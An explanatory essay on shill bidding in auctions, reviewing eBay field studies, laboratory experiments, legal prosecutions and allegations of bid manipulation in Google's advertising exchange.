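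Engelberg and Williams (2009), in *eBay's proxy bidding*, look for a shill-bidding strategy they call "Discover-and-Stop". It exploits eBay's automatic bidding system, which charges one step above the second-highest bid but never more than the winner's maximum. Suppose a buyer has set a maximum of $50 and each step is $1. A shill who bids $47 moves the price to $48. The shill then bids $49.20, which would normally move the price to $50.20. The price reaches only $50, so the shill learns the buyer's maximum and stops bidding. The buyer now pays their full maximum.

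Engelberg and Williams estimate that sellers or their accomplices place 1.39% of all eBay bids in this way. If auctions average 6.4 bids each, as the Toyota auctions did, such bids could affect at most about 9% of auctions, and fewer if shills bid several times in the same auction. The estimate covers only this strategy, so it does not contradict the higher figures.

### What shill bids did to prices

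In Chen and colleagues' data, cars sold for an average of 70% of their Blue Book value, a standard guide price for used cars. Listings with suspected shills started at an average of 13% of that value, and other listings at 47%. eBay charged the same listing fee whatever the starting price, so the sellers suspected of using shills did not start low to save on fees. Chen and colleagues think these sellers did so to attract bidders and then used fake bids to push the price up.

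To separate the effect of the fake bids from that of the low starting price, Chen and colleagues used a regression that also controlled for factors such as mileage, warranty and the seller's reputation. They report that sellers who use shills set starting prices lower by about 8% of Blue Book value, are 0.38 percentage points more likely to sell, and get sale prices higher by 5.5% of Blue Book value.

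The price effect is probably smaller. In the same regression, the gain from shilling shrinks as the starting price rises, and the 5.5% figure allows for only part of this. If b is the starting price as a share of Blue Book value, a suspected shill changes the sale price by

0.0726 − 0.334b

The gain from shilling is positive only if the car's starting price is below 22% of its Blue Book value. At 13%, the average starting price for shilled listings, the gain is about 2.8% of Blue Book value. An honest listing that started 8 percentage points higher would have sold for slightly more, though less often. Auctions with many bidders are also more likely to include someone wrongly suspected of shilling and to end at a high price, which could make shilling look more effective than it is.

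Experiments avoid this problem because the researchers know which bids are fake. Engelberg and Williams auctioned 30 pairs of tickets to Chicago Cubs baseball games and used Discover-and-Stop in the last five minutes of some auctions. Chen and colleagues report that the average price rose from $73.79 to $76.65, or about 4%, though these averages leave out any tickets that the shill won. Nikitkov and Bay (2015) sold computer memory cards online, and the half of their auctions with shill bids ended at prices 16% to 44% higher than the rest.

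A higher sale price doesn't always mean a higher profit. In *The Effect of Different Reserve Prices on Auction Outcomes*, Barrymore and Raviv (2009) auctioned identical $20 Starbucks gift cards, using reserve prices or shill bids to set a minimum. Every kind of minimum reduced the number of bidders. Higher minimums raised the average sale price, but the sellers earned the most with no minimum. Barrymore and Raviv expect minimums to work better for expensive items or when there are few buyers. This fits the earlier finding that a blind fake bid adds almost nothing when there are many buyers.

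The platform may gain from shilling too. In Engelberg and Williams's model, eBay's profits are higher with shill bidding than without it. eBay's "second chance offer" also makes shilling less risky by letting a seller offer the item to the runner-up if the winner does not pay. Marshall (2023), in *Identification in English Auctions with Shill Bidding*, notes that a seller whose shill has won can use this to sell to the highest real bidder.

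### What price records can reveal

Marshall asks what a researcher can learn from prices alone if any auction might include a shill. Suppose three real buyers value a bottle of perfume at $60, $50 and $30. If we ignore bidding steps, an ascending auction ends between $50 and $60 whatever a shill does. If the shill drops out early, the price is $50. If the shill outbids everyone, the recorded price is $60, although no real sale takes place.

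This leaves a wide range of possible values. Suppose auctions with three bidders end below $50 half the time. If all three bidders are real and have independent values from the same distribution, exactly half of all buyers must value the item at less than $50. If one of the three may be a shill, the share could be anywhere from 29% to 71%:

1. The price is at least the lower of the two real values. If F is the share of buyers with values below $50, the lower value is below $50 with probability 1 − (1 − F)². This must be at least 1/2, so F is at least 0.29.
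2. The price is at most the higher of the two real values, which is below $50 with probability F². This must be at most 1/2, so F is at most 0.71.

The range also contains the right answer if there is no shill. Prices can sometimes show that the simple model of three honest, similar buyers is wrong, but the cause might be a shill or a real buyer with unusual tastes. A seller who uses such records to set a reserve price faces the same uncertainty.

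Surveys can show whether buyers worry about shill bidding, but they do not measure how often it happens because buyers cannot see who is behind a bid. Marshall cites a 2007 report by Britain's Office of Fair Trading in which users of online auctions described shill bidding as a common problem.

If buyers expected shills, they might wait until the last moment to bid, leaving a shill no time to respond. Bose and Daripa (2017) theorize that shills would then have to bid late too. To test this, Chen and colleagues identified suspected shills a second time, without using the timing of their first and last bids. Suspected shills made up a smaller share of late bidders than of earlier ones, whether "late" meant the last 30 minutes, the last five minutes or the last 5% of the auction. Chen and colleagues suggest that most buyers were either unaware of shills or not worried enough to change their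 behavior. Sellers may also have thought late fake bids were too risky.

### Laboratory auctions with human sellers

In a laboratory experiment, researchers know every buyer's value and can see every fake bid. *Shill Bidding and Information in eBay Auctions* (Ingebretsen Carlson and Wu, 2022) reports an experiment with 180 students in Barcelona. Each group had one seller and four buyers, whose values were between 0 and 100. The seller sold two identical items in separate one-minute auctions under eBay's rules, and the winner of the earlier auction sat out the later one. Each participant played 20 rounds.

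In one version, sellers could not bid. In the other two, they could pay a small fee to bid in the later auction, and buyers knew this. In one of these two, sellers could also see the bids from the earlier auction.

A buyer who loses the earlier auction gets another chance with one fewer rival, so buyers should bid less than their value in the earlier auction. In theory they should bid two thirds of their value, and without shill bidding they bid 0.67 of it on average. A buyer who expects a shill in the later auction has less reason to wait, so should bid more in the earlier one.

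Shill bidding raised prices by about 17% in the earlier auction and 27% in the later one. The theory predicted increases of about 11% and 7% when sellers had not seen the earlier bids. In that version, buyers bid in the earlier auction as if they expected a shill bid of about 46 in the later one, but the actual average was 27, counting sellers who did not bid as bidding zero.

In the later auction, sellers used shill bids about three quarters of the time but did not earn significantly more than sellers who could not bid. Shill bids raised prices, but about 15% of the time the seller who placed one won the item and earned nothing. Sellers gained in the earlier auction, where shill bidding was impossible, because buyers were trying to avoid the later one. Seeing the earlier bids helped sellers choose their shill bids but did not raise prices.

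Buyers reacted less strongly in Dianat and Freer's sealed-bid experiment, where they lowered their bids too little and overpaid. In *Shill bidding and trust*, McCannon and Minuci (2020) found that buyers bid less when shilling was possible, in both first-price and second-price auctions. In first-price auctions, participants who showed less trust in a game that measures it also bid less. A losing fake bid can't change what the winner pays in a first-price auction, so the lower bids there probably reflect general distrust. According to Chen and colleagues, sellers in McCannon and Minuci's experiment earned less than they would have if shilling had been impossible.

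Sellers also lost in the common-value experiments by Kosmopoulou and De Silva. The possibility that the seller would bid did not change how many people entered the auction, so the loss seems to come from more cautious bidding.

These experiments cover ascending, first-price and second-price auctions, and the field studies cover ascending online auctions. None of them tests whether fake bids lose money for a seller who draws winners at random at a posted price, or for one who samples the bids. The losses predicted for these two auctions come from calculations, which need fewer assumptions about how buyers think because a buyer with a private value and a single bid should bid truthfully in both. But the studies did not test how real sellers or buyers would behave in those auctions.

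### Chandelier bids and the law

It is widely known that some bids in auction rooms come from the seller. Komo and colleagues trace the phrase "bidding off the chandelier" to the lights of the grand auction rooms, where auctioneers would acknowledge bids that nobody had made. The conditions of sale at Christie's in New York still allow the auctioneer to move the bidding "backwards or forwards" at will.

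According to PPC Land, a news site about online advertising, the legality of a seller's own bids in the US depends on disclosure. The Uniform Commercial Code, whose sales rules every state except Louisiana has adopted, lets a seller bid if buyers have had notice. If the seller bids secretly, the buyer can cancel the purchase or take the goods at the last good-faith bid. A buyer who chooses the lower price recovers only the overcharge. If a fake bid adds $40 and buyers discover one in ten of them, a seller who only has to refund the $40 when caught still gains an average of $36. Deterrence therefore depends on cancelled sales, damaged reputations and prosecution for fraud.

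A well-known prosecution began with an abstract painting on eBay that carried the forged initials of the painter Richard Diebenkorn. Bidding reached $135,805 in May 2000. In March 2001, a federal grand jury indicted Kenneth Walton, Kenneth Fetterman and Scott Beach for fraud, accusing them of bidding on each other's items through more than 40 accounts. Walton pleaded guilty and gave up his law licence, and a court sentenced Fetterman to nearly four years in prison. The scale of the bidding is uncertain even in this case. According to PPC Land, the indictment covered more than 500 auctions worth about $450,000, while a *New York Times* headline that Marshall cites put the number at 1,100.

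New York's attorney general settled another case in 2007 with the jeweler Ezra Dweck and his company over more than 232,000 bids worth about $5 million. They paid $400,000, about 8% of the bids' value, and accepted a four-year ban from the industry. SnapNames, the domain-name reseller whose executive bid in its auctions for more than four years, refunded customers with 5.22% interest.

eBay bans sellers from bidding on their own items and extends the ban to their family, roommates and employees. Whatnot, a live-shopping platform, announced in July 2026 that shill bidding had fallen by almost 80% in six months. Over the same period, user reports fell by 45% and detection signals rose fivefold. Whatnot did not publish totals or explain what it had counted, so outsiders cannot tell how much shill bidding remains.

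### Google's advertising auctions

An auction operator can also change real bids, which may be harder for outsiders to notice than invented ones. In *Foundations of Platform-Assisted Auctions*, Chung, Wu and Shi describe how a platform in a second-price auction could overstate the second-highest bid to the buyer, understate it to the seller and keep the difference. In 2023, the US Department of Justice sued Google, accusing it of manipulating the auctions on its advertising exchange, AdX, and monopolizing the market.

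Private companies have made more specific allegations, which PPC Land summarizes. The advertising company Teads alleges that, from 2013, a Google program called Project Bernanke altered Google Ads advertisers' bids before sending them to AdX, which used the second-price rule at the time. The program allegedly lowered the second-highest of these bids and raised the highest.

Suppose two advertisers bid $10 and $8 through Google Ads, and the best bid from elsewhere is $6. If Google passes on both bids unchanged, the exchange price is $8. If it cuts the $8 bid to below $6, the price falls to $6 and the website selling the space receives less. If the outside bid is $11 instead, Google can win the space at $11 by raising the $10 bid to $12. These altered bids differ from shill bids because they come from real advertisers, and the lowered one harms the seller.

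OpenX, a rival exchange, alleges that a feature called Last Look let AdX see the best bid from competing exchanges before submitting its own. Raptive, another company suing Google, describes Bernanke and a successor called Alchemist as auction rigging. Google disputes these descriptions.

On April 17, 2025, a court in Virginia found Google liable for monopolizing the markets for ad exchanges and for the software that websites use to manage their advertising space. This finding concerns monopoly, so it does not by itself settle the private claims about altered bids. As of late July 2026, the court had not decided on remedies.

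Most display-advertising exchanges moved to first-price auctions between 2017 and 2019, and disputes have since shifted to reserve prices, which the industry calls floors. A floor that applies to only one advertiser affects that advertiser's price much as a shill bid would. In January 2026, the Media Rating Council, a US industry standards body, published standards that require auctioneers to disclose floors and apply them equally to every buyer. Weeks earlier, in response to antitrust pressure, Google had restored websites' ability to set different floors for different buyers.
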